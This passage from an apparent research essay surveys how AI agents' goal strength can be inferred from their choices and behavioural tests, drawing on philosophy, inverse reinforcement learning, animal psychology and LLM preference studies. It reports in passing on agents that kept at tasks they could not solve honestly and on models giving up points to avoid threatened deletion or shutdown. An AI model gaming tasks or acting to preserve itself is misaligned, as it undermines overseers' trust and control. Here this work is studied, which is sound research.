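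Shard theory allows for this pressure. *Shard Theory* describes large shards as negotiating with one another, and says that perfect negotiation would look much like the pursuit of one blended goal with a term for each value. With poorer negotiation, a person might stay away from bars for months and then drink heavily after a single cue. It also gives the example of someone who turns down a place at a top law school, despite the money, for fear that the environment would make them more selfish. The values active at the time of the decision keep the person out of a situation that would strengthen a rival value.

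A consistent agent can still value many things, so consistency doesn't require one simple goal, let alone the declared one. It also doesn't make the agent predictable in every situation. *Shard Theory* notes that a policy has to satisfy each value only in the situations where that value is active, and that nothing determines what the policy does elsewhere.

The pressure toward consistency also depends on whether the agent sees the losses or its training scores reflect them. If the purchasing agent handled both kinds of message in one long job, it could see the fees accumulate. But language-model agents often start each job with a new context and the same weights. If "deadline" jobs and "cost" jobs are separate, and a grader scores each one on its own terms, no score reflects the waste, so training doesn't push the agent to remove the inconsistency. Agents with long-lasting memory, or agents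 trained on much longer jobs, would face more pressure.

The maze network is a small example of the same thing. After 200 million steps of training, it still pursued both the cheese and the corner. Pursuing both had barely reduced its reward in training, because the cheese was always near the corner. The main point in dispute is whether far more capable agents would resolve such conflicts themselves, before any training penalised them, and evidence from a network this small can't settle it. The finding that larger models aren't reliably more consistent on hard questions doesn't settle it either, because an agent's answers can vary between attempts while its goals stay the same.

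## What can choices reveal about goal strength in principle?

Suppose an agent told to maximise profit keeps buying low-emission shares, and an observer concludes that its concern for emissions is stronger than its goal of profit. If the purchases are the only evidence, using that conclusion to explain them is circular. Whatever the agent had bought, the observer could have said that it acted on its strongest motive, because "strongest" would only mean "the motive it acted on".

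### Is motivational strength an empty idea?

Philosophers have had the same worry about people. In the 1980s, Irving Thalberg questioned what theorists mean when they rate one desire as stronger than another. Treating the motive a person acts on as the stronger one also gives the wrong answer when two motives are tied. *Motivational Ties and Doing What One Most Wants* mentions someone who chooses between two practically identical copies of a book. Taking one copy doesn't show that they wanted it more.

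The idea has content only if a goal's strength is something other than its winning out over other goals. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, discusses three main candidates for what strength is: how intensely someone feels a desire, how highly they value its object, and how much power the desire has to produce action. Feelings are an unreliable guide even in people. Smokers report stronger cravings when they expect a chance to smoke soon, though Burdman doubts that the desire itself has become stronger. Nobody knows whether an AI agent has any feelings to measure.

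Value judgements are also a poor guide to goal strength. *Akrasia, reasons, and causes* rejects Davidson's claim that anyone who judges one action better than another is more strongly motivated to do it. Gemma failed to press the buttons it had identified as best, which suggests similar caution about language models.

The philosopher Alfred Mele treats a desire's strength as a causal power. As Burdman explains this view, a stronger desire contributes more to a person's inclination to act, but other things can prevent the action. Even if lightning left a man permanently unable to try to do anything, there would still be a fact about which of his desires had been stronger.

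Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, defends a qualified link between motivational strength and action: when people act intentionally, they do, or try to do, what they are most strongly motivated to do. This isn't true by definition, since it is false that people always want to do whatever they are intentionally doing more than anything else they think they can do, which is a similar claim. Mele imagines a man who most wants to dribble one basketball while tossing another in the air. He drops the second ball but intentionally keeps dribbling, even though he wanted to do both more than he wanted to dribble.

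Mele also allows that someone might sometimes act on a weaker desire because the process that turns desires into attempts is biased towards it. Similarly, an AI agent whose software requires an extra confirmation before every sale might keep a share even though it is slightly more disposed to sell it.

This defence distinguishes strength from winning, but it doesn't provide a way to measure strength. An observer can do that by estimating strength from some choices and using the estimate to predict others. Suppose an agent has five goals, and the observer makes it choose between the two goals in each possible pair. The 10 pairs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of choices, but only 120 fit a ranking from strongest to weakest. An agent that chose at random would fit some ranking only about 12% of the time, so the claim that an agent's goals have an order of strength could easily turn out to be false.

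The simple model of choice makes a more exact prediction. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should pick A over C about 88% of the time. This is because b times the difference in value is about 1 for each of the first two pairs, and the differences add, so it should be about 2 for A and C. Jaipersaud and Creager used this kind of evidence when they scored goals and harms separately, then predicted choices between them.

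### What the choice model cannot recover

Even if strength is well defined, choices may not reveal it. In the simple model, an agent's choices depend only on b(wg − c), where b is choice precision, w is the goal's weight, g is progress and c is the value of the alternative. Suppose one agent has b = 1, w = 2 and c = 1, while another has b = 2, w = 1 and c = 0.5. For both agents, b(wg − c) = 2g − 1, so they continue with the same probability at every value of g. That probability is 27% when g = 0, 50% when g = 0.5 and 73% when g = 1.

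One of these agents puts twice as much weight on its goal, and the other chooses twice as precisely. By varying g, an observer can learn that bw = 2 and bc = 1, but can't learn w or c alone. Dividing bw by bc gives w/c = 2, so the observer knows that one unit of progress is worth twice as much to the agent as the alternative, but not how much the agent values either.

Even the direction of the preference depends on assuming that the agent tends to pick what it prefers. An agent with b = −1, w = −2 and c = −1 also has b(wg − c) = 2g − 1. It dislikes both its goal and the alternative, and it tends to pick whichever it dislikes more. This is a strange way for an agent to work, but its choices can't rule it out.

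Measuring the alternative in an outside unit helps compare goal strength within one agent, but not between agents. Suppose the alternative is an offer of m points, each worth v to the agent, so that c = vm. With g = 1, an agent with w = 2 and v = 0.2 is equally likely to stay or leave when offered 10 points. An agent with w = 2 and v = 0.1 is equally likely to stay or leave when offered 20. The second agent looks twice as committed, but it puts the same weight on its goal and values each point half as much.

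Choices are also ambiguous because they depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed. If it thinks continuing has probability p of producing progress g, the goal's pull is pwg. A goal with w = 4 and p = 0.5 therefore has the same pull as one with w = 2 and p = 1. If b, c and g are all 1, the agent continues 73% of the time in both cases. A coding agent that gives up on a bug might have a strong goal of fixing it but little confidence that it can.

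To tell the two cases apart, the observer has to change what the agent believes. If the agent with w = 4 learns that continuing is certain to work, its chance of continuing rises to 95%. The agent with w = 2 was already certain, so its chance stays at 73%. This test assumes that the agent believes the new information and that the information doesn't change how much the agent values the goal. Watching more choices under the old belief would not help.

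### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same kind of inference from whole sequences of actions. It searches for a reward function (an assignment of rewards to situations) that would explain the agent's behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the policy takes action 1 in every state, which is only a matter of how one labels the actions. It is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

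(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, P₁ and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving between states under action 1 and another action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The condition therefore means that, from every state, action 1 leads to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to.

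Many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy equally good. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell add further requirements to choose among the candidates. One approach is to prefer a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This produces a useful answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researchers, not the behaviour.

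For example, a robot in a corridor of three squares always moves right until it reaches the right-hand square, then stays there. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the three squares would explain this behaviour, as would 0, 0 and 100, or 0.5, 0 and 1. With the last set, the robot prefers the left-hand square to the middle one, but crosses the middle to reach the right-hand square, which it prefers to both. Its behaviour therefore doesn't reveal how it ranks the left-hand and middle squares.

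Changing the environment can help distinguish between possible goals. If someone blocks off the right-hand square, a robot with rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 will go left. Moving the coin in CoinRun separated possible goals in a similar way. In principle, an observer could resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching an optimal agent under every possible set of rules for how actions change the environment. The observer still couldn't tell rewards of 0, 0 and 1 from rewards of 0, 0 and 100, because multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change how an optimal agent acts.

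Real agents make mistakes, so many later methods, like the simple model of choice, assume that an agent picks better options more often but not always. This assumption works badly when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose an agent always measures each block once because it wrongly believes that one measurement is accurate. A method that allows only for random mistakes would probably infer that the agent dislikes measuring or cares little about the height of its tower.

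### Inferring goals and irrationality together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't reveal both an agent's goals and its pattern of mistakes. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and a planner may be perfect, biased or even perverse. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward, such as one that always produces that policy whatever the reward.

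In the hedge fund, an agent that keeps its low-emission shares might want profit but have a bias towards leaving things as they are. It might want low emissions and pursue them competently. It might even want to minimise profit, but have a planner that aims at the opposite of whatever it wants. More observations wouldn't show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly.

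When several explanations fit the facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

A planner and a reward function explain an agent's policy if they produce it together, and the simplest explanation is the one with the shortest program. Adding a little code to run that planner on that reward function gives a program that outputs the policy. A little more code turns the policy into a trivial explanation, such as that the agent wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that it wants to take exactly the actions it takes. These trivial explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and also takes little code, so a sensible explanation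 is never much simpler than its opposite.

This argument shows that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to rule out trivial or reversed explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of people's behaviour is more complex than the trivial ones. They support this with informal arguments. A full account of human irrationality would have to specify the size of each bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently. These arguments may be weaker for trained agents, because developers know a good deal about the training that produced them, although that knowledge doesn't come from watching the agents choose.

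The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which can express the steps above in little code. No definition of a reasonable language is generally accepted, but building a language to favour one explanation would be another way of assuming the answer.

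Inferring preferences may still be possible despite this argument. People often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. An observer who adds enough of them can rule out the strange explanations, but should state the assumptions along with the result.

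If two explanations of an agent's choices imply the same action in every situation, the ambiguity between them doesn't matter for predicting the agent until something changes the agent itself. Suppose a developer improves the hedge-fund agent's planning without changing what it wants. The agent should then start selling its low-emission shares if it wants profit, but keep them if it wants low emissions.

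The ambiguity matters more for a system that has to serve someone's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that, without assumptions about the true reward function, every policy carries a large risk. For any policy, some possible reward function would make its loss, compared with the best policy, at least half the worst possible loss.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

An observer can avoid some of these problems by testing how well a proposed goal predicts what the agent does, without claiming to have found its true goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for this called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Like Arike and colleagues, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues follow Dennett's approach to attributing goals.

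The score is relative to a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every average level of utility that some policy could achieve, the researchers take the most random policy that achieves it. The result is a family of policies that pursue the goal with varying success and otherwise assume as little as possible. The score compares the best predictor in that family with a uniform guess:

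MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | o_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the agent's actual policy and π* ranges over the family. The sum is over each decision D, where o_D is the information available to the agent at D and n_D is the number of options. E_π is the average when the agent follows π.

In the researchers' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. In a single decision like this one, each policy in the family picks an option with probability proportional to exp(βU), where β plays the part of choice precision. The best predictor has β = 0.69 and also gives the mouse a 0.8 chance of moving towards the cheese. Its average log probability is

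0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess has an average of log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

MEG can be read as the amount of evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. At 0.19 per decision, the choices made over 20 decisions would typically be about 47 times as likely under goal pursuit as under random choice. Evidence builds up with each decision, so scores from tasks with different numbers of decisions aren't directly comparable. A mouse that moved away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because MEG counts reliable avoidance as goal-directed.

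Doubling every utility doesn't change the MEG score, because the best predictor then has half the β and makes the same predictions. This is sensible, since the scale of a utility function is usually arbitrary, but it means that MEG can't recover the weight on a goal any more than the simple model of choice can. MEG also includes no competing incentive, so an agent that would give up its goal for the smallest bribe could still get the maximum score in a test with no bribes.

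MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner without stepping into a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They took an optimal policy and made it act at random between 10% and 90% of the time. The score fell towards zero as the share of random actions rose.

The researchers also made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction. An optimal policy then scored lower for the stated goal, because more policies could do well, so success was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they let an algorithm search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The policy went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its movements better than the stated one.

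The CliffWorld results also show that MEG can fail to separate ability from motivation. The researchers changed only how often the policy acted at random, but the score would also have fallen if an agent had lost interest in its goal. Similarly, one mouse might want the cheese but misjudge its direction 20% of the time, while another always knows where the cheese is but chooses to go the other way 20% of the time. If the observer records only the position of the cheese and the mouse's moves, both mice score 0.19.

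Better records can separate some cases. If the observer also knows what the first mouse smelled, and the mouse always moved towards the smell, the mouse gets the full score of 0.69 for its decision. Limits on reasoning are harder to record than a misleading smell, which is why Everitt and colleagues measured abilities on separate subtasks.

MEG also has trouble distinguishing a goal from a means to it. Suppose an agent can affect a shop's sales only by keeping its website online. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, the agent will score at least as high for the means as for the end. An agent could therefore score high for keeping the site online even if it does so only for the sake of sales.

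If a measure of goal-directedness counts actions themselves as goals, any agent that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by measuring only goals over outcomes. But if they leave out the outcome the agent is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* criticises their definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This conclusion is right if "objectively" means that the agent's behaviour alone should determine which outcomes to consider. It seems too strong if "objectively" means that different observers can get the same answer, since they can once they agree on the outcomes and the possible goals.

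The score can also change when the agent's goal hasn't. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different action at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for an agent that works with real companies or people.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

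Measuring a goal is most useful if the result predicts what the agent will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how well past behaviour can predict this under favourable assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as if it has a model of the world and chooses the option that this model predicts will bring the most utility. They also assume that the observer can see the utility and has data on every option. Their last assumption, which they call grounding, is that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

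Even then, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do. In the paper's example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two in five patients have a particular level of blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of those patients, and B works for half of them. The system will now treat people who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at that level.

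For the 40% of patients who already had that level, the drug changes nothing. These patients contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to treatment A's lead in expected success rate across the whole population. For the other 60%, the data don't show how either treatment would work once their blood pressure had changed. The agent might believe that A would work for all of them and B for none, or the reverse. Its preference for A, measured as the difference in expected success rates, could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

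Because this range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the original data equally well. In one, the new drug would leave A with an 80% success rate and B with 20%. In the other, the rates would be 40% for A and 80% for B.

More overlap between the old and new environments makes prediction easier. If the two treatments had these same success rates among patients who already had that blood pressure, the observer could rule out B once those patients made up more than two-thirds of the population, because A's lead among them would outweigh any possible results among the rest.

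The paper also calculates how the range changes when the observer knows less or the new environment differs in other ways.

| What the observer can assume | Range for the agent's preference for A |
|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, visible utility and a known change | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same, but the agent's beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the agent pursues a proxy that is favourable in at least 90% of cases where the intended outcome is good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
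| Blood pressure changes for an unknown reason, but 90% of new patients are known to have that level | −0.55 to 1 |
| Blood pressure changes in a completely unknown way | −1 to 1 |

The last range contains every possible value, so past behaviour provides no information about which treatment the agent will prefer. The same happens if the observer knows nothing about how the agent's proxy relates to the intended outcome. An agent that only notices large differences in utility is also harder to predict, because the observer has to show that one option is better by enough for the agent to notice.

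An observer can narrow the range by watching the agent in several environments, particularly if someone has deliberately fixed some of the relevant conditions. Knowing how causes and effects are connected also helps. For example, the observer might know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once they account for some measured characteristic of the patient. They could then learn something about the patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, which would narrow the range further.

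Some motives stay hidden even with complete data about past behaviour. On one definition, an agent intends to be fair if it believes that its decision would bring the same utility had the person affected belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with an agent that believes this. It is also compatible with agents that expect a large difference in utility.

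These ranges allow for every world model that fits the data, including implausible ones. A developer who knows how an agent was trained may make much better predictions. But the agents described in earlier sections don't reliably choose the best option according to their own beliefs, and their learned goals aren't always visible. For such agents, past behaviour alone will usually support weaker predictions than those in the first row of the table.

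### What remains identifiable

Choices can still reveal several useful quantities if the observer makes the right assumptions.

| Quantity | What it describes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Which of two goals the agent favours | The agent tends to choose what it values more, and expects to succeed equally often at both |
| Switching point | The inducement at which the agent is equally likely to stay or leave | Its beliefs and situation don't change during the test |
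| Exchange rate | How much of one thing compensates for losing a unit of another | Values add together and grow in proportion to the amounts |
| Precision | How sharply choices change around the switching point | The amount of noise stays the same |

Suppose an agent can make one unit of progress on its goal or take some points instead. It chooses progress 73% of the time when offered 5 points and half the time when offered 10, so its switching point is 10 points. Using v for the value of a point as before, these results give bv = 0.2 and bw = 2, so the exchange rate w/v is 10 points per unit of progress. If another of the agent's goals has a switching point of 20 points in the same test, that goal is twice as strong, measured in points.

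The observer can then predict that, with two units of progress at stake and an offer of 15 points, the agent will continue about 73% of the time. If it almost always leaves, at least one assumption is wrong. The agent may value the second unit of progress less than the first, or it may doubt that it can achieve both. In either case, 10 points is still its switching point for one unit of progress, but the observer can't use it as a general exchange rate.

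## Which behavioural tests can measure goal strength?

Animals can't describe their motivation, so psychologists have long measured it by changing how much effort an action takes or what it achieves, then recording whether the animal keeps doing it. The same methods suit AI agents, whose statements about their goals may be wrong. They are easier to apply to agents than to animals, because a researcher can run one agent hundreds of times from an identical starting point.

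### Does the action stop when its result loses value?

An agent that keeps working may have a strong goal or only a habit. Outcome devaluation distinguishes the two by making the result worthless and checking whether the agent works less. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made one of the foods unappealing by pairing it with a drug that caused nausea. Rats pressed less if this was the food they had earned than if it was the free food, so nausea alone didn't explain the change. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn from tasting it again and had to rely on what they already knew about the lever and the food.

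Adams reported the next year that the result depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 carried on much as before. Extra training made the action look more persistent but depend less on its outcome. However, in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce this effect in people.

To apply the test to an AI agent, a researcher might ask it to collect prices from 50 websites for a report. After 20 sites, the researcher tells the agent that the client has cancelled the report and nobody will use the prices. In other runs, the researcher tells it that an unrelated report has been cancelled, to check whether any interruption would make it stop. An agent that continues only when its work still has a use is acting for the sake of the result. gpt-oss-20b failed something like this test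 when it picked up a key that opened nothing, although that key had never been useful in that maze.

A devaluation test shows whether a goal controls an action, but not how strong the goal is. It still makes sense to run it first, because an agent that continues for no reason will look extremely committed in any test of persistence.

### How much work, discomfort or expense?

A progressive-ratio schedule measures how much work a subject will do for a reward before it quits. William Hodos introduced it in 1961 with rats that pressed a lever for sweetened milk. Each serving required more presses than the last, and the session ended when a rat had not pressed for 15 minutes. The last requirement a rat completed, called the break point, rose when the milk was richer and when the rat was hungrier.

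One schedule common in later drug research requires 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25 and 32 presses for the first ten rewards, and 40 for the eleventh. A rat that earns ten rewards and then quits has a break point of 32, after 126 presses. An AI version could require an agent to search more and more documents for each record it adds to a database. But by the time the requirement reached 40, the agent's context would contain 126 searches, and the agent might stop because it had lost track of the goal. Starting each requirement in a fresh context would separate the effect of the number of searches required from the effect of a long history.

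The break point also depends on how burdensome the work is for the subject. A drug that makes pressing tiring can lower the break point without making food less attractive. Similarly, an agent trained to keep its outputs short might have a low break point for every goal that requires long outputs.

Obstruction tests put something unpleasant between an animal and its goal. In the late 1920s, Carl Warden and colleagues at Columbia University separated rats from different incentives with an electrified grid and counted how often they crossed it in 20 minutes. With each drive at its strongest, rats averaged 22.4 crossings to reach their young, 20.4 for water, 18.2 for food, 13.8 for a mate and 6.0 for a chance to explore. Crossings for food rose as rats went longer without it but eventually fell, presumably because the rats were weak. The number of crossings therefore depends on both motivation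 and the ability to cross.

For an AI agent, the obstacle could be a tool that often returns an error, or a setback like the falling tower described earlier. The obstacle should be one the agent is allowed to overcome. If it is a security restriction, an agent might score low because it respects the restriction, and a high score might be a reason for concern.

Consumer-demand tests make something harder to get and measure how far consumption falls. In 2001, Georgia Mason and colleagues gave 16 farmed mink access to seven compartments, one of them empty, through doors that the researchers could make heavier. The mink pushed heavier doors to reach a pool of water than to reach any other compartment. The empty compartment helped show how much of their effort reflected interest in the resources rather than in going through doors.

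Economists summarise such results as elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in consumption for each 1% rise in price. For an agent with a limited number of tool calls, the number of calls an action requires can take the place of price. Suppose the agent uses some calls to check facts and others to improve the layout of a report. When a check and a layout change require the same small number of calls, it makes 20 of each. If doubling the calls required for a check reduces checks to 18, the elasticity is log(18/20) / log 2, or about −0.15. If doubling the calls required for a layout change reduces layout changes to 8, the elasticity is about −1.32. The agent seemed equally interested in accuracy and layout when both required few calls, but its interest in accuracy falls much less when more calls are required.

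### When is quitting reasonable?

In any of these tests, an agent might stop because stopping is the right decision. People often continue when they should stop. Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?* (2025) describes an online game that Sneha Aenugu and John O'Doherty used to study this. Players collected cards in three suits and scored when they completed a suit, which took seven cards in one version. The odds of drawing each suit changed between blocks of the game.

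Suppose a player who needs seven matching cards has five cats and no hats, and a new block begins in which 80% of draws are hats and 10% are cats. Collecting the two missing cats will take 20 draws on average, while collecting seven hats will take about nine. If the block is long enough, the player should abandon the cats, even though that goal is more than two-thirds complete. Someone who only counted abandoned goals would mistake this switch for weak commitment.

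Players tended to stay with the suit they were already collecting even when another was a better choice, though they differed widely. They persisted more than two computer players, one that followed the current odds and one that also preferred to complete suits where it could, so a preference for early rewards can't fully explain why people stayed. Aenugu and O'Doherty found that players' choices fitted a measure they call momentum, which is progress so far multiplied by the rate of progress. Following momentum scored nearly as well as forecasting and required much less calculation. Telling players more about the odds changed their behaviour, so some of their persistence probably came from uncertainty.

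*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) argues that sticking with a goal can be sensible even when it leads to worse results in a particular task. Persistence saves the effort of constantly reconsidering and protects a plan from passing temptations, such as a takeaway next door when someone has decided to cook. It also provides motivation when the real benefit is distant or abstract, as when people who play football for their health concentrate on winning.

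Holton and colleagues point to an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep their goal once they saw the costs, although they had invested nothing in it. The common explanation for over-persistence, that people hate to waste what they have already invested, doesn't seem to account for this result.

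Persisting with a goal becomes harmful if nothing can make a person stop. Holton and colleagues suggest that people compare their current goal with a threshold, such as its usual rate of progress, instead of with every alternative. Animals seem to use a similar rule when they leave a patch of food once its yield falls below the average elsewhere. In one experiment, as people progressed towards a goal, they attended less and less to improvements in other goals, but still responded when their own goal lost value.

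This suggests that a test could tell a weak goal from a sensible decision to quit by varying the chance of success separately from the attractiveness of the alternative. In the simple model of choice, where p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success and b, g and c all equal 1, three kinds of agent would continue with these probabilities.

| Agent | Success is likely (p = 0.9) | Success is unlikely (p = 0.1) |
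|---|---|---|
| Strong goal (w = 4), quits when prospects are poor | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Weak goal (w = 1) | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Strong goal (w = 4), ignores the fall in its prospects | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When success is unlikely, an agent with a strong goal and good judgement gives up about as readily as an agent with a weak goal, and an agent that ignores its chances of success appears to have the strongest goal. A test of persistence can identify a weak goal only when success is likely. A test that uses nearly impossible tasks would therefore reward the wrong kind of persistence, such as that of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve honestly.

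### Preferences from thousands of small choices

Most tests on language models have used choices described in text, which are much cheaper to run than long tasks. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers asked about each pair several times, in both orders, and then fitted a utility to every outcome:

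P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than the other outcome's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The curve has nearly the same shape as in the simple model of choice, and large variances have the same effect as low choice precision.

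In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time. The fitted utilities also partly predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of these answers.

Such choices might depend on wording. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions, adding typing errors, relabelling the options, rephrasing the request and placing it after long software logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across versions, which is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but individual choices could still flip when the correlation covers hundreds of outcomes. Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide a preference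 for position, because a model that always picked the first option would score 50% on every pair and look indifferent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They asked models to compare all seven with the same 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven versions in only 41.3% of comparisons, or 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%.

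These figures may understate the models' coherence, since one small dip fails the whole sequence. If each of the six steps had an independent 91% chance of going the right way, only about 57% of sequences would pass. But a model that always rejected all seven versions would pass without showing any sensitivity to them. The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues may be smaller than it seems. Most outcomes in a random triple are probably far apart in value, while neighbouring versions of one outcome are close enough that a small bias can reverse a choice between them.

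### Points against pain

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street et al., 2024) set a declared goal against a competing incentive. The researchers told each model to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, which earned it that many points. They also told it that choosing 3 would cause momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another version, choosing 2 brought pleasure. They ran each of nine models 50 times at each level. In a control without pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs, so they all understood the game.

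Four of the nine models, all since replaced, switched from mostly maximising points to mostly avoiding pain or seeking pleasure as the pain or pleasure became more intense. Keeling and colleagues fitted a logistic curve and calculated the switching point as −β₀/β₁, where β₀ is the intercept and β₁ the slope. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra unit of pain on the numerical scale cut the odds of choosing 3, the option with the most points, by about 94%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level, so they had no switching point within the range. The researchers think safety training may explain this.

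The model also gave up only one point by moving from 3 to 2, so a switch at intensity 5 shows only that it treats that description of pain as outweighing one point. Varying the points as well as the pain would show whether the model needs a description of more intense pain to give up more points.

The wording of the scale affected the results in this experiment. GPT-4o switched from maximising points to avoiding pain on the numerical scale but made no clear switch on the verbal one. Command R+, a model from Cohere, gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating". It also chose pleasure more often when it was "extremely mild" than when it was "mild", perhaps because the word "extremely" influenced it more than the meaning of the phrase. If a model misreads the scale, the point at which it switches doesn't measure the strength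 of its goals.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain and pleasure with consequences that could apply to an AI system, including deletion, shutdown, less computing power and free time. They tested eight models on six consequences at 11 levels of intensity, including zero. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, but only five met their stricter standard for a coherent trade-off. That standard may be too strict. GPT-4o's choices changed greatly as the threatened restrictions on its abilities increased, but this counted as only a weak trade-off because the change wasn't steady.

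The zero level is especially useful because it can show whether a model reacts to the mention of a penalty even when there is none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the most points until the deletion level reached about 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.1 switched as soon as the level was above zero. GPT-4o's fitted switching point for shutdown was −5.56, with a slope of −0.40. This gives it only about a 10% chance of choosing 3 even at level zero, where there was no shutdown to avoid, so it seems to have reacted mainly to the mention of shutdown.

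What a choice can show also depends on the alternative. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which researchers altered a model's activations in a direction associated with pain, then offered it a button that did harm. When the alternative was a harmless action, such as turning on a lamp, pain produced more harmful choices than sadness by at least 13 percentage points in every comparison. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, one model chose harm 56.2% of the time under the pain direction and 55.9% under a sadness direction, which on its own would suggest that pain had no special effect.

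### Will a model work for what it prefers?

A model's preference between two described outcomes might not affect its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities using the method of Mazeika and colleagues, and these predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fit. They then asked each model to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Other models compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

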